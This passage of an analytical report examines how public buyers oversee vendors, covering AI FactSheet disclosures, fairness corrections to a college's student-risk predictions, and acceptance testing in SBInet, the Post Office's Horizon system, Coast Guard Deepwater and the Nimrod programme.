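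One of the seven cities developed its own measures for a gunshot detection system after the vendor provided neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to conduct them. The NYPD had not developed its own measures for ShotSpotter. Employees elsewhere disagreed about who should monitor performance. Several thought vendors should, while others wanted to do it themselves because a vendor has little reason to report bad results.

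### What vendors write on a FactSheet

Many local governments now ask vendors the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. The buyers wrote the questions but left the most important choice, how to measure performance, to the vendor. Under "performance metrics", a vendor can name any measure and report its score on any test.

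*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. The researchers scored each answer on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. An answer got a 1 if it gave little or no relevant information, a 2 if it gave some and a 3 if it was specific. To get a 3, an answer about testing had to give the method, the results, who did the evaluation and when the vendor would test again. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements.

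Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. None scored 3 on performance. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a figure for it.

Vendors that reported a figure typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". That figure is of little use to a city, because a chatbot that answers 90% of questions about library opening hours correctly may do far worse on who qualifies for housing benefits, and a rival that scored 80% may have been tested on harder questions. Another vendor was more candid, reporting that its chatbot had reached 79.5% on the vendor's own measure of precision, against a target of 90%. That answer scored 2 because the vendor did not explain how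 it ran the test.

When asked about performance, some vendors cited a business benefit. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A product can save writing time and still make serious errors, and checking for them can use up much of the time saved, as some Draft One users found. Saving time is still a legitimate reason to buy software, and some agency staff cared more about whether a product solved their problem than about how it worked.

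The vendors had reasons to disclose little. They expected that anything they gave a government would become public and competitors could read it. Many also build on models from larger companies and do not know what data went into them. These are good reasons for saying little about training data or methods, but weaker ones for leaving out performance, since a vendor can test the finished product and publish its error rate without revealing how it works.

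The scores rate the vendors' answers, so a vendor with a poor FactSheet may still have a good system. The study covers only vendors that chose to take part in a disclosure scheme, and others may disclose less.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city can then ask who does the review, what they see and how often they overrule the software. A privacy specialist at one agency said that its vendor was willing to give imperfect answers because it knew the questions weren't a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and tests. A city that gets a useful answer in conversation should also put it in the contract.

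### When the buyer can adjust only the outputs

A buyer that discovers a problem after signing often can't inspect or retrain the vendor's model, but it may still be able to change what happens to the model's scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this could achieve, using records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses a vendor's software to predict which new students will not complete their programmes on time, so that advisers can offer them help.

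The researchers had no access to the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type. They trained it on half of 168,550 student records, adjusted its probabilities on a quarter, and kept the last quarter, 42,138 records, for the final test. They treated the replica as a black box and applied six published methods for making predictions fairer between groups.

A "struggling" student here is one who did not complete the programme in time. A miss is a struggling student whom the system predicts will succeed, so no adviser gets in touch. A false alarm is a successful student whom the system flags for help. Before any correction, the system predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. The table gives the results when the researchers tried to make the system fairer between these two groups.

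| Method | What it does | Predictions changed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Leaves the predictions alone | 0 | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair | Moves one alert threshold for everybody | 942 | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalculates the scores separately for each group | 0 | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions to favour the group marked as disadvantaged | 1,141 | 38% | 58% |
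| Modification with bias scores | Reverses the predictions that look most biased, within a limit on lost accuracy | 76 | 44% | 55% |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a stand-in model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and replaces some predictions | 706 | 44% | 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a separate threshold for each group, aiming to predict success for half of each | 15,485 | 16% | 9% |

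The last method missed far fewer struggling students, but only because it flagged just over half of all students. The college's advisers could not contact that many people, and the method would have wrongly flagged half of the successful international students.

Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to about 20. Both methods require one group to be labeled disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions applied that label to the smaller group, international students, even though the system already predicted success for them more often. Bias mitigation moved 706 of them from "at risk" to "likely to succeed". The published error rates imply that roughly 570 of these students did struggle, so they would have lost an adviser's attention because of the correction.

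McConvey and colleagues call international students the "already-advantaged" group, but whether that is right depends on how a flag affects students. If it mainly stigmatizes them, a group with fewer flags is better off. If it brings useful help, struggling international students were worse off from the start, because the system missed 56% of them, compared with 44% of struggling domestic students. A college can't use a formula to choose between these views, and it has to choose before it can say which way a correction should go.

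The researchers also reran both methods, defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower rate of predicted success. Reject option then cut the gap to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version could make corrections only for a minority group.

The paper's title refers to corrections that improve a fairness score without helping students. The best example is the gender test, in which the researchers used modification with bias scores to make successful men and successful women equally likely to get a correct prediction. The method did so almost perfectly, by predicting success for nearly everyone. The system then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. The fairness score didn't count these misses because, like New York's formula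 for ShotSpotter, it counted only one kind of error.

McConvey and colleagues argue that vendor control leaves a college unable to detect or override mistakes like the choice of the smaller group. This seems too pessimistic. They found the mistake by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, and a college with its own student records could do the same without seeing inside the model. But it would need staff who can do the analysis, and many colleges lack them.

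The study covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether their replica's predictions resembled those of the real system, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The college also counts a student who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful. The researchers used past records, so they did not observe whether a flag led an adviser to help anyone.

The study also lacks a comparison with a buyer who can change the model. Some of the conflict between fairness measures is mathematical. When groups succeed at different rates, even a developer with full access generally can't equalise every measure at once. To find out how much the vendor's control harms students, researchers would have to retrain the model on the same records, with fairness as a training objective, and check whether it misses fewer students while flagging the same number.

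## SBInet and Horizon: acceptance tests for two government IT systems

A buyer usually has the most power over a vendor just before it accepts a system, because it can still refuse to pay. The buyers in two large government purchases gave up much of that power. SBInet was a surveillance system for US borders, and Horizon was the accounting system for British post offices. Horizon contained no AI and SBInet contained little that people would now call AI, but auditors and a public inquiry have published the systems' test records and acceptance terms in unusual detail.

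### What SBInet had to detect

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted a "virtual fence" along the borders with Mexico and Canada. In September 2006 its border agency, Customs and Border Protection, hired Boeing to design, build, test, deploy and maintain one. The Coast Guard had similarly put contractors in charge of its Deepwater fleet programme. Radars on towers would detect movement, and ground sensors would pick up footsteps and vehicles. An operator would use a camera to identify what had set them off, such as a person, a vehicle or an animal. Software would show everything on one screen so the Border Patrol could decide whether to send agents.

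GAO examined the programme in several reports titled *Secure Border Initiative*. The January 2010 report covers the testing, and the May 2010 report covers the requirements, schedule and costs. The agency's programme office wrote the requirements. Boeing wrote the test plans and test cases, and its staff ran the development tests while government staff watched.

The programme office was supposed to review Boeing's test documents before the tests. Its reviewers told GAO that they had too little time and no detailed criteria for judging the documents. For one plan, the government waived the contract's review period, and the test went ahead without a review.

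### Test procedures rewritten during the test

A test case lists the steps testers must follow and the results they should see. In the component and system tests of late 2008 and early 2009, Boeing's testers departed from the written steps in 72% of the test cases, including all 12 for the whole system.

Many changes were trivial, such as adding a step to click "OK", but others replaced the entire procedure. In one case, testers crossed out a step confirming that the system had received sensor detections and wrote by hand that they had not tested those sensors. A contractor hired by the government to check Boeing's work reported another case, in which testers passed the radar after having it scan only a small area chosen in advance, for a shorter time. Passing that test showed only that the radar worked in the chosen area.

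In April 2009 the programme office wrote to Boeing that changes to the system tests appeared "designed to pass the test" rather than to establish whether the system met its requirements. An unwritten rule required a government witness to approve each change before the testers carried it out, and GAO found that staff generally followed it. Government witnesses had therefore probably approved the changes that the office complained about. A witness who did not write the procedure and is working to a tight schedule will find it hard to tell whether a change corrects an error in the test or makes the test easier to pass.

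The border agency admitted that there were too many changes, but said that those in the system tests were largely "procedural steps" that "did not affect the verification activity". Officials blamed the rushed schedule, a lack of rehearsals and ambiguous requirements, which the testers interpreted differently from the people who wrote the procedures. This plausibly explains most of the 72%, since a vendor trying to rig a test has no reason to correct the colour of an indicator light. GAO worried that tests that had changed so much, with no documented process for controlling the changes, might not show whether the system worked, but it did not accuse Boeing of cheating.

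### Defects and the agents' own trial

Testing and development turned up 1,333 defects between March 2008 and July 2009. GAO's Randolph Hite said the tests were working as they should by uncovering defects, Biesecker reported for Defense Daily. But new defects generally appeared faster than Boeing fixed existing ones. The programme office relied on Boeing to rank defects by urgency, and 801 of the 1,333 (60%) had no ranking, so the office could not tell how many were serious.

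Five problems led DHS to postpone installing SBInet equipment at the first site: radar circuit breakers tripped, workstations crashed, camera images were blurred, towers swayed too much in bad weather, and bad weather set off false radar detections. By May 2009, officials reported that they had a fix or a workaround for each. The workaround for the circuit breakers was to reset them remotely, which saved a trip to the tower but left the cause unresolved.

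Border Patrol agents tried the system for about a week in spring 2009 and compared it with the equipment they already had. They thought the shared screen was a significant improvement, but found that the new cameras had half the range of those on their existing mobile units. Programme officials attributed some complaints to unfamiliarity. The Border Patrol replied that the agents had used the older systems and had two days' training on the new one. Boeing's tests could not have shown that the new cameras had a shorter range than the old ones, because they compared the system with its requirements and not with the equipment agents already used.

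### A lower acceptance threshold

In November 2008, while the component tests were under way and shortly before the system tests, the programme office lowered all three of the thresholds it considered critical:

| Measure | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items of interest that the system detects | 95% | 70% |
| Share of detected items that it identifies correctly | 95% | 70% |
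| Share of required time that it is available | 95% | 85% |

An operator can identify only what the system has detected, so the first two thresholds multiply. The system had to identify about 90% of the people and vehicles crossing the border under the old thresholds (0.95 × 0.95), but only 49% under the new ones (0.70 × 0.70).

Those percentages apply only while the system is running. The third change raised the permitted downtime from about 18 days a year to 55, not counting planned maintenance. If people cross at the same rate during outages, the old standard required the system to identify about 86 of every 100 people who cross, and the new one about 42. Smugglers who noticed an outage and crossed during it would lower the figure further. None of the three measures limited false alarms, even though false radar detections were among the five serious defects.

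The buyer made these cuts itself. The programme's executive director told GAO that officials had set the original figures without properly understanding what capabilities they needed. GAO also pointed to the limits of commercially available equipment.

A lower threshold can be the right decision. If no product can reach 95%, a buyer that insists on it will get either nothing or a misleading test result, while an accurate figure of 49% helps the buyer judge whether the product is worth the price. But DHS did not make that comparison. It planned to spend at least $1.3 billion on this first stage, yet it had no complete, up-to-date cost estimate and had not projected the benefits, because officials considered it too early to do so.

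Boeing had more influence over the detailed requirements, which fell from 1,286 in October 2008 to 880 in September 2009. The programme office dropped 281, some because they were badly written or duplicated others, and many because DHS chose to use its existing network instead of one designed by Boeing. GAO approved of that choice. The other 125 were waivers and deviations, which the programme defined as requests from the contractor to deliver something that did not meet a requirement, permanently or temporarily.

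The specification required ground sensors to distinguish people, vehicles and animals, but the sensors chosen for the first sites could recognise only possible vehicles. The cameras had to be usable at 10 kilometres but could not reliably identify people beyond 5, and the radar reached 10 kilometres instead of the required 20. Boeing had not written the original requirements, but through its requests it helped revise them to fit the equipment. Officials expected to grant more exceptions after the agents' trial.

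### The replies and the end of SBInet

DHS called the January report factually sound and accepted most of the recommendations in both reports. In October 2010 a spokesman told The Washington Times (2010) that the border agency had improved the management it inherited from the previous administration, and that Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had ordered a reassessment of the project that January.

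Both GAO reports reproduce written comments from DHS but none from Boeing. Boeing's position on billing is clearer. According to Washington Technology's *DHS paid millions in SBInet invoices without sufficient details, GAO says* (2011), the company refused requests for more detail to support its invoices because the agency's policies did not require any, and the agency paid in full every time.

DHS announced in January 2011 that it was ending SBInet and would buy a different mix of technology, as GAO later recorded. Boeing had received about $780 million. By early 2010, Congress had provided roughly $1.5 billion for surveillance systems, towers and related infrastructure. The first stage was originally meant to cover 655 miles, but the first two sites were designed to cover 53, less than 3% of the border with Mexico.

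### Horizon's private finance contract

SBInet's failures mostly meant lost money and border coverage for the government, whereas Horizon's errors harmed sub-postmasters, who had no part in buying the system. Sub-postmasters run most British post offices under contract with the Post Office, and they had to cover any shortfall in their branch's accounts. Before Horizon, about 80% of the network kept its records on paper.

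ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the British computer company ICL, won the Horizon contract in May 1996. The Japanese company Fujitsu later ran the system under its own name. The two customers were the Post Office and the Benefits Agency, which paid welfare benefits through post offices. The best account of the contract from the vendor's side is *First Witness Statement of Anthony Oppenheim* (Oppenheim, 2022), which Pathway's commercial and finance director wrote for the public inquiry into the scandal that followed.

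The government bought Horizon under its Private Finance Initiative. Pathway would pay to build the system and earn a few pence per transaction, but only once the service was running. Like performance-based acquisition in the United States, this was meant to reward results and leave the method to the vendor. Oppenheim thought it could work only if the customers settled their requirements clearly and early, which they did not do. The contract listed 289 points on which the parties still had to agree, and Oppenheim recalled about 100 more that it implied. The customers had promised to complete the detailed requirements within 90 days but missed the deadline.

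The Benefits Agency withdrew in May 1999. Pathway, which had spent around £300 million, negotiated a new contract with the Post Office that paid it partly for reaching milestones. Some important points were still open, including how Horizon would send branch data to the Post Office's central accounting system and how the two sides would reconcile the figures.

Paying for results also gave the Post Office less reason to examine how Horizon worked inside. Susan Harding, who worked on the project for the Post Office, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that her team's testing mostly concerned the data reaching the back office and whether the weekly accounts were still valid. Oppenheim believed that Pathway disclosed all the relevant defects it knew of, but the Post Office still depended on Pathway to explain them.

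### The dispute over incident 376

Every branch produced a weekly cash account, a summary of its receipts, payments, cash and stock. Horizon sent the Post Office this summary and, separately, a record of every transaction. During a trial in about 300 branches in 1999, Post Office staff rebuilt the summaries from the transaction records and found that their results did not always match the summaries Horizon had sent. The parties logged the problem as acceptance incident 376.

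The counter software sometimes recorded a transaction without all the data needed to send it on, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999). Such transactions counted in the branch's summary but never reached the central system. By 10 August Pathway had explained only part of the fault. The Post Office had found the fault through its own weekly comparison, which it said it could not continue once Horizon was installed nationwide.

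Whether Horizon passed depended partly on how serious each incident was, and the Post Office and Pathway disagreed about that. *Fax from Keith Baines to Jeff Triggs re Incident Reports (Horizon)* (Baines, 1999), sent by one of the Post Office's negotiators, includes Pathway's analysis of one problem. Pathway estimated that it affected about 1% of branches a week and saw no sign of an error in the cash account itself, only in the transaction reports. A list Baines sent the same day rates incident 376 both "Low" and "High". The low rating was presumably Pathway's, since Baines promised in the fax to send the Post Office's analysis of four high-severity incidents.

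Pathway's argument was reasonable on the evidence it described, because a branch's summary could be right even if a transaction went missing on its way to the Post Office. But the summary could also be wrong. According to a fault record that Oppenheim quotes, one branch balanced its books on 9 November 1999 while Horizon's data for one product were missing, and £1,049 therefore did not appear in the cash account. The Post Office, which supplied the product data, had requested the change that led to the mistake, so the vendor was not solely to blame. The sub-postmaster, however, had no control over either company's data.

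The Post Office refused acceptance in August. ICL Pathway's *Acceptance Proposal for Acceptance Incident 376* (1999) records that the Post Office called Pathway's plan for fixing the incident "still immature". The Post Office also refused to wait until March 2000 for extra controls. Over the following weeks, the companies argued over the incidents in workshops attended by an outside expert, Peter Copping.

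By September the Post Office was looking for a compromise. One of its internal briefings, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), called acceptance by 24 September "by no means certain" and suggested raising conditional acceptance with ICL. Pathway could ask Copping for a ruling on the most serious incidents, and the briefing's author saw no way to prevent that.

The Post Office and Pathway were both in a hurry. The Benefits Agency planned to start moving its payments to bank accounts in 2003, and the Post Office needed computers in its branches before then to keep the customers. Pathway needed the milestone payments. Oppenheim described the two companies' incentives as "well aligned".

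On 24 September, the companies signed a compromise that treated Horizon as accepted from that day, although 13 incidents, including 376, still needed work. *Documents relating to the Second Supplemental Agreement* (Ostberg, 1999), a bundle from the law firm Slaughter and May, contains the text. In October, Pathway received £68 million for acceptance.

Under the same agreement, no more than 0.6% of the cash accounts that the Post Office received between 3 October 1999 and 14 January 2000 could disagree with the transaction records. If Pathway exceeded this error rate, the Post Office could postpone the national roll-out, which was due to resume in late January, even though it had already accepted the system.

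It is unclear who proposed the 0.6% figure. Pathway wrote the plan for resolving incident 376 that the agreement refers to. But in a dispute about training, the Post Office drafted the criteria for success while Pathway argued for a lower severity rating, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Workshop (5)* (1999). Since 0.6% is well below the 1% that Pathway had reported in August, the Post Office may have negotiated a lower figure, or Pathway may have expected its repairs to achieve it.

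### What 0.6% meant across the network

With about 1,700 branches due to have Horizon by early November, the limit allowed only about ten mismatched accounts a week during the monitoring period. Across the 18,527 branches in the full roll-out, the same rate would allow 111 a week, or nearly 5,800 a year. If the errors occurred at random across branches, about 27% of branches would have at least one mismatch within a year (1 − 0.994⁵² = 0.27).

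These figures are the maximum the threshold allowed, and the true number may have been much lower. Pathway was also building an automatic check to catch mismatches so that staff could correct them. Many mismatches affected only the Post Office's copy of the data and cost sub-postmasters nothing. People also make mistakes on paper, so the old system's error rate would have been a useful comparison.

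The measure had two weaknesses that a lower threshold would not have fixed. It counted accounts and ignored amounts, so a mismatch of a penny counted as much as one of £2,000. It also compared two of Horizon's own records. Suppose a customer deposits £100 and the software records the deposit twice. The transaction list and the cash account both show £200, so they match and the contract's measure records no error. But the till received only £100, so the sub-postmaster appears to have lost the other £100.

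The Post Office needed its two sets of figures to agree so that it could settle with clients such as the Benefits Agency, while sub-postmasters needed Horizon's figures to match the cash in their branches. Errors like the double deposit affect only the match with branch cash, which the acceptance terms did not measure.

### Whom the terms protected

To protect the Post Office, the agreement required Pathway to pay £228,000 towards the weekly comparisons, plus £229 for each mismatch the Post Office reported. Pathway also indemnified the Post Office against losses from problems before the automatic check was in place. It had to help satisfy the Post Office's auditors, so that incident 376 would not lead them to qualify the Post Office's accounts.

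The Post Office would continue its weekly comparison until, for four weeks in a row, Pathway's automatic check had caught every mismatch the comparison found. This was a sensible way to test the vendor's check before relying on it. But the check, like the measure, compared records with other records.

Sub-postmasters received no comparable protection. When Pathway corrected an error in the data, it had to report the correction to the Post Office, along with any assumption it had to make. The agreement did not require anyone to tell the branch. It also did not provide for compensating a sub-postmaster or pausing a demand for money while the companies investigated.

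The terms did include some help for branch staff. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999) shows that the managers' course in the trial had failed to teach people to complete their cash accounts. The agreement provided for more training and set targets for Pathway's telephone help desk. One target was that no branch should have to call twice about the same cash account problem in one accounting period, but Pathway would also have met it if a sub-postmaster gave up after the first call.

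A third agreement, in January 2000, tightened the checks and set out which company had to correct which errors. If a user finalised an account after Horizon had warned them that receipts and payments did not match, the agreement classed the account as "Not Data Error". Yet a sub-postmaster who saw the warning might have no idea why the totals differed. Oppenheim reads the terms as an acknowledgement that the companies would not always be able to find the cause of an imbalance.

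The companies knew branches were struggling. Sub-postmasters in the 1999 trial had warned that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*. But the attendance lists for two of the September workshops, including the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Workshop (7)* (1999), show only the two companies and Copping. A sub-postmaster there might have asked what would happen to a branch whose account was wrong.

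The roll-out resumed on 24 January 2000, and Pathway met all four of its roll-out milestones. In February 2001 the Post Office's chief executive, John Roberts, told a parliamentary committee that the product was "working extremely well".

### What the acceptance terms did not cause

In the following years the Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls that Horizon had created. It prosecuted many of them, and many others lost their jobs or went bankrupt, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained everything you need to know*. The acceptance terms contributed to this by letting the roll-out continue with a measure that could not detect some of the errors that mattered most to branches. They also did not require anyone to tell a sub-postmaster when an account might be wrong.

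But a stricter threshold would not have prevented the scandal. A 0.1% limit would still have allowed about 19 mismatches a week, and it would not have counted errors that appeared in both records. The 1999 tests also covered only the first national version of the software, and Pathway was already planning another for September 2000. The Post Office could have accepted Horizon on the same terms and still avoided most of the harm by investigating shortfalls before demanding money.

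The Post Office chose to recover the money instead. According to a Post Office document read out at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), the company issued a correction to a branch when it found a discrepancy between the branch's records and a client's. The sub-postmaster then usually either had to pay the shortfall or received a credit. That procedure is fair only if someone can establish whether the branch or the software caused the discrepancy.

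The Post Office also withheld what it knew when it prosecuted sub-postmasters. In *Bates v Post Office*, the sub-postmasters' civil case, Mr Justice Fraser did not need to decide who at the Post Office had known what, or when. In *Hamilton*, a later case about criminal convictions, the Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had known of problems with Horizon, of different bugs, and of complaints from around the country about inexplicable discrepancies. Post Office Limited acknowledged this in its *Closing Submissions* to the inquiry.

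The 1999 agreement could have helped the defendants. It showed that the Post Office had negotiated over mismatched accounts before the national roll-out and agreed to tolerate a certain number of them. A defence lawyer who had seen it could have asked what the company had done to rule out a software error in the client's branch.

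## Deepwater and Nimrod: defence contractors assessing their own work

Contractors did much more of the specifying and checking in two defence programmes than in SBInet, where the US border agency wrote the requirements itself, or Horizon, where the Post Office checked the figures every week. In the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, a joint venture turned broad goals into specifications, built to them and certified some of its own work. For the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, BAE Systems prepared much of the document that should have identified the aircraft's dangers. The Coast Guard lost eight patrol boats, and 14 people died aboard a Nimrod.

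### Hiring a contractor to run the whole programme

A lead systems integrator is a contractor, or team of contractors, that a government hires to run a large programme in which many kinds of equipment must work together. It may draft requirements, choose suppliers, buy the parts and test the result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010). In an ordinary purchase, the buyer does several of these jobs itself.

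US agencies turned to integrators mainly because they thought they lacked the engineers and managers to do the work themselves. The Defense Department says its acquisition workforce shrank by more than half between 1994 and 2005, while its programmes became larger and more complex. Supporters also argued that companies understood new commercial technology better and could design a fleet as a whole. For example, a ship might need only a cheaper radar if the aircraft working with it had sensors with a longer range.

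An integrator may write requirements that suit its own products, or choose its own subsidiaries as suppliers. The general conflict-of-interest rule on writing requirements does little to stop this, because an integrator writes the detailed requirements after it has won the competition.

The Army used this arrangement for Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors. Boeing and Science Applications International Corporation served as integrator and made decisions jointly with the Army. *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2007 GAO review, accepted that this let them respond flexibly to changing priorities but warned that it put the Army's long-term oversight at risk. The Pentagon had also let the Army budget with its own cost estimates, although independent estimates were significantly higher. In 2008 the Army extended the integrator's role to early production, and a GAO official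 told Congress that the Army had given up a key point of leverage, the choice of who would build the equipment. In June 2009 the Pentagon announced that it was cancelling the contract and told the Army to divide the work into separate programmes.

The Air Force had tried a related policy, called "total system performance responsibility", on satellite programmes in the 1990s. GAO later concluded that the policy had eroded the Pentagon's ability to manage its space programmes.

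### What the Coast Guard handed over

Deepwater was a plan to replace or modernise the Coast Guard's ocean-going fleet. O'Rourke's *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs* (2010) cites a 2006 estimate that the plan would cost $24 billion and include 91 new cutters, 124 small boats and 247 aircraft. In June 2002 the Coast Guard awarded a performance-based contract to Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

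The Coast Guard supplied broad goals, such as being able to intercept illegal immigrants, and the joint venture worked out the specifications for each ship and aircraft (GAO, *Coast Guard*, 2008). Officials told GAO's auditors that they had bought the proposal as a package and could not reject any single part of it. The Coast Guard began taking back these tasks in 2007.

| Task | Under the original arrangement | After the 2007 reforms |
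|---|---|---|
| Integrating the ships, aircraft and electronics | Joint venture | Coast Guard |
| Writing the statement of work for each order | Joint venture | Coast Guard project managers |
| Writing the detailed test plans | Mainly the joint venture | Coast Guard project managers |
| Leading the teams that settled problems of cost, schedule and performance | Joint venture | Coast Guard |
| Making technical decisions | Joint venture, with Coast Guard experts advising | Coast Guard technical authorities, starting with engineering |

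The advisory role was a serious weakness. While the joint venture was designing the National Security Cutter, the largest of the new ships, Coast Guard engineers warned that it might not last as long as required and recommended changes. Officials told GAO that the engineers were ignored. Parts of the hull turned out to be too weak for 30 years at sea, and fixing them later cost more than changing the design would have.

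The joint venture was also responsible for the paperwork on 892 of the 987 hull, mechanical and electrical standards that the first of these cutters had to meet. A builder normally supplies evidence about its own ship, and this can work well if someone else examines that evidence. But outside bodies had a minimal role, and the Coast Guard was short of staff to examine it.

The joint venture risked little under the contract if it performed poorly. O'Rourke lists critics' complaints that it could earn bonuses for "attitude and effort", that the penalties were too weak, and that the firms could tailor requirements to fit their own products. In May 2006 the Coast Guard extended the contract by 43 months for performance it considered good but not excellent, and six months later it withdrew the converted patrol boats.

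### Eight patrol boats and their certificates

The Coast Guard had planned to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet and fit them with new electronics, so that they could serve until replacements arrived. The first converted boat was ready in March 2004, and structural problems soon appeared. In June 2005 the Coast Guard stopped after eight boats, both because of these problems and because it had decided that the design could not meet its needs after the attacks of September 2001. The hulls kept bending, and some split. The boats stopped operating in November 2006, and in April 2007 the Coast Guard decided to scrap the conversion, on which it had spent about $96 million.

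Meanwhile, a former Lockheed engineer had complained about the boats' cables, electronics and cameras. He had spent two and a half years trying to make the contractor comply with the contract. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) upheld two of his four allegations.

The Deepwater contract required all new cable to be low-smoke, because ordinary cable jackets give off toxic fumes in a fire. About 85 cables on each boat did not comply. The contractor asked for an exception in May 2004, explaining that some cables came with other companies' equipment or did not exist in a low-smoke version. Those may have been good reasons to change the requirement, but the contractor had wrongly certified that it met the requirement as written. The Coast Guard approved the exception in December 2004 without finding out how flammable or toxic the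 substitute cables were. At least four boats already had them by then.

The other confirmed allegation concerned equipment mounted outside, which had to survive extreme weather. The inspector general found 30 components on the patrol boats, and 12 on the small boats they carried, that did not meet the contract's environmental requirements, although the contractor had certified that they did. For one boat, the *Matagorda*, the contractor stated on the certificate that no weather requirement applied and that certification was "not really beneficial", although it cited a military standard containing weather limits in the same paperwork.

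The inspector general pointed out that anyone at the Coast Guard who had reviewed this certificate would have noticed the problem. The Coast Guard said it did not know until July 2005, by which time it had accepted seven of the eight boats.

In August 2006 the contractor argued that testing every component would be expensive and "of limited value", and that the boats would probably never face the worst weather in the specification. By then all eight were stationed at Key West, Florida. The Coast Guard had originally intended to use them on the Atlantic, Pacific and Gulf coasts but had moved them to Florida because of the structural problems, so the contractor was using one failure of the conversion to excuse another.

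Philip Teel, the president of Northrop Grumman Ship Systems, testified in early 2007 that self-certification happened only in some foreign contracts. The inspector general's report, published shortly afterwards, reproduces examples of self-certification. Teel may have meant only the shipbuilding work, but the contractor had certified the cables and electronics itself.

The inspector general did not uphold two of the engineer's allegations, and in both cases the equipment complied with the contract. The engineer had feared that the cable shielding would let classified signals leak out, but tests found that it did not. His complaint about the cameras had more substance, because the contract required a video surveillance system without saying what it should cover, and the contractor installed four cameras that left gaps around the boat. Even an honest certificate would not have listed those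 gaps as a fault, because no one had specified that the crew needed to see in every direction.

The inspector general's findings show that the contractor made false statements about its compliance and that the Coast Guard did not check them. That is a reason to distrust the arrangement, but the certificates did not cause the hulls to fail. The inspector general said the boats had stopped operating for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

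In May 2007 the Coast Guard revoked its acceptance of all eight boats, and in December it asked the joint venture to negotiate a repayment of $96.1 million. Some observers doubted that the government had a strong legal case. The government would have been in a better position if it had refused the boats on delivery.

Parts of Deepwater went better than the patrol boats. GAO testified in 2007 that the first delivery was on or ahead of schedule for seven of ten classes of ship and aircraft. But a year later, GAO found that the Coast Guard had paid for and received equipment, including the first National Security Cutter, without determining whether the planned capabilities would meet its needs.

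### The Coast Guard takes back control

In April 2007 the Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would become its own systems integrator. "We've relied too much on contractors to do the work of government," he said, blaming tight budgets and a shortage of contracting staff. The Coast Guard began to write more detailed specifications, buy each type of ship or aircraft separately and use outside experts more. The American Bureau of Shipping, an independent body that sets standards for ships, would review about 200 certifications from the third National Security Cutter onwards.

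The Coast Guard was still short of staff after it stopped outsourcing the management of Deepwater. In 2008 almost 20% of its acquisition posts were vacant, and it still relied on contractors for some of the expertise that managers need. For example, all the cost analysts in its aviation programme worked for support contractors.

A buyer that writes its own specification can rush it just as a contractor can, and the Coast Guard continued to buy ships before it was ready. When it ordered the first Fast Response Cutter directly from a shipyard in September 2008, it had no approved operational requirements or test plan. It expected to have at least 12 of these cutters delivered or under contract before operational testing ended in 2012. The risk was smaller than with the converted boats, because the Coast Guard had chosen a proven design, held a competition and written a basic requirements document.

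Some critics thought that handing oversight to a private integrator was bound to create a conflict of interest, while others, including GAO, considered the approach basically valid but the Deepwater contract badly designed. The contract made matters worse, since a buyer can use an integrator and still keep the right to reject a part, overrule a design or send its own inspectors. But the Coast Guard hired an integrator because it lacked the people to do these things, so a better contract might have given it rights it could not use.

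By 2007 Congress had required the Pentagon to limit integrators' financial interests in the systems they managed. It later restricted new contracts for integrators, and the Pentagon added those restrictions to its procurement rules in January 2010. That autumn Congress passed a bill that barred the Coast Guard from using private integrators, with some exceptions, and required open competition for its future acquisition contracts.

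### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. The first Nimrod to join the RAF, in October 1969, was XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment at the bottom of the fuselage. A duct carrying very hot air ran through the compartment and ignited the fuel. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no system to put it out.

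The manufacturers had introduced this combination in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace, a predecessor of BAE Systems, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The RAF therefore needed someone to examine the modified aircraft, and a safety case was a good opportunity.

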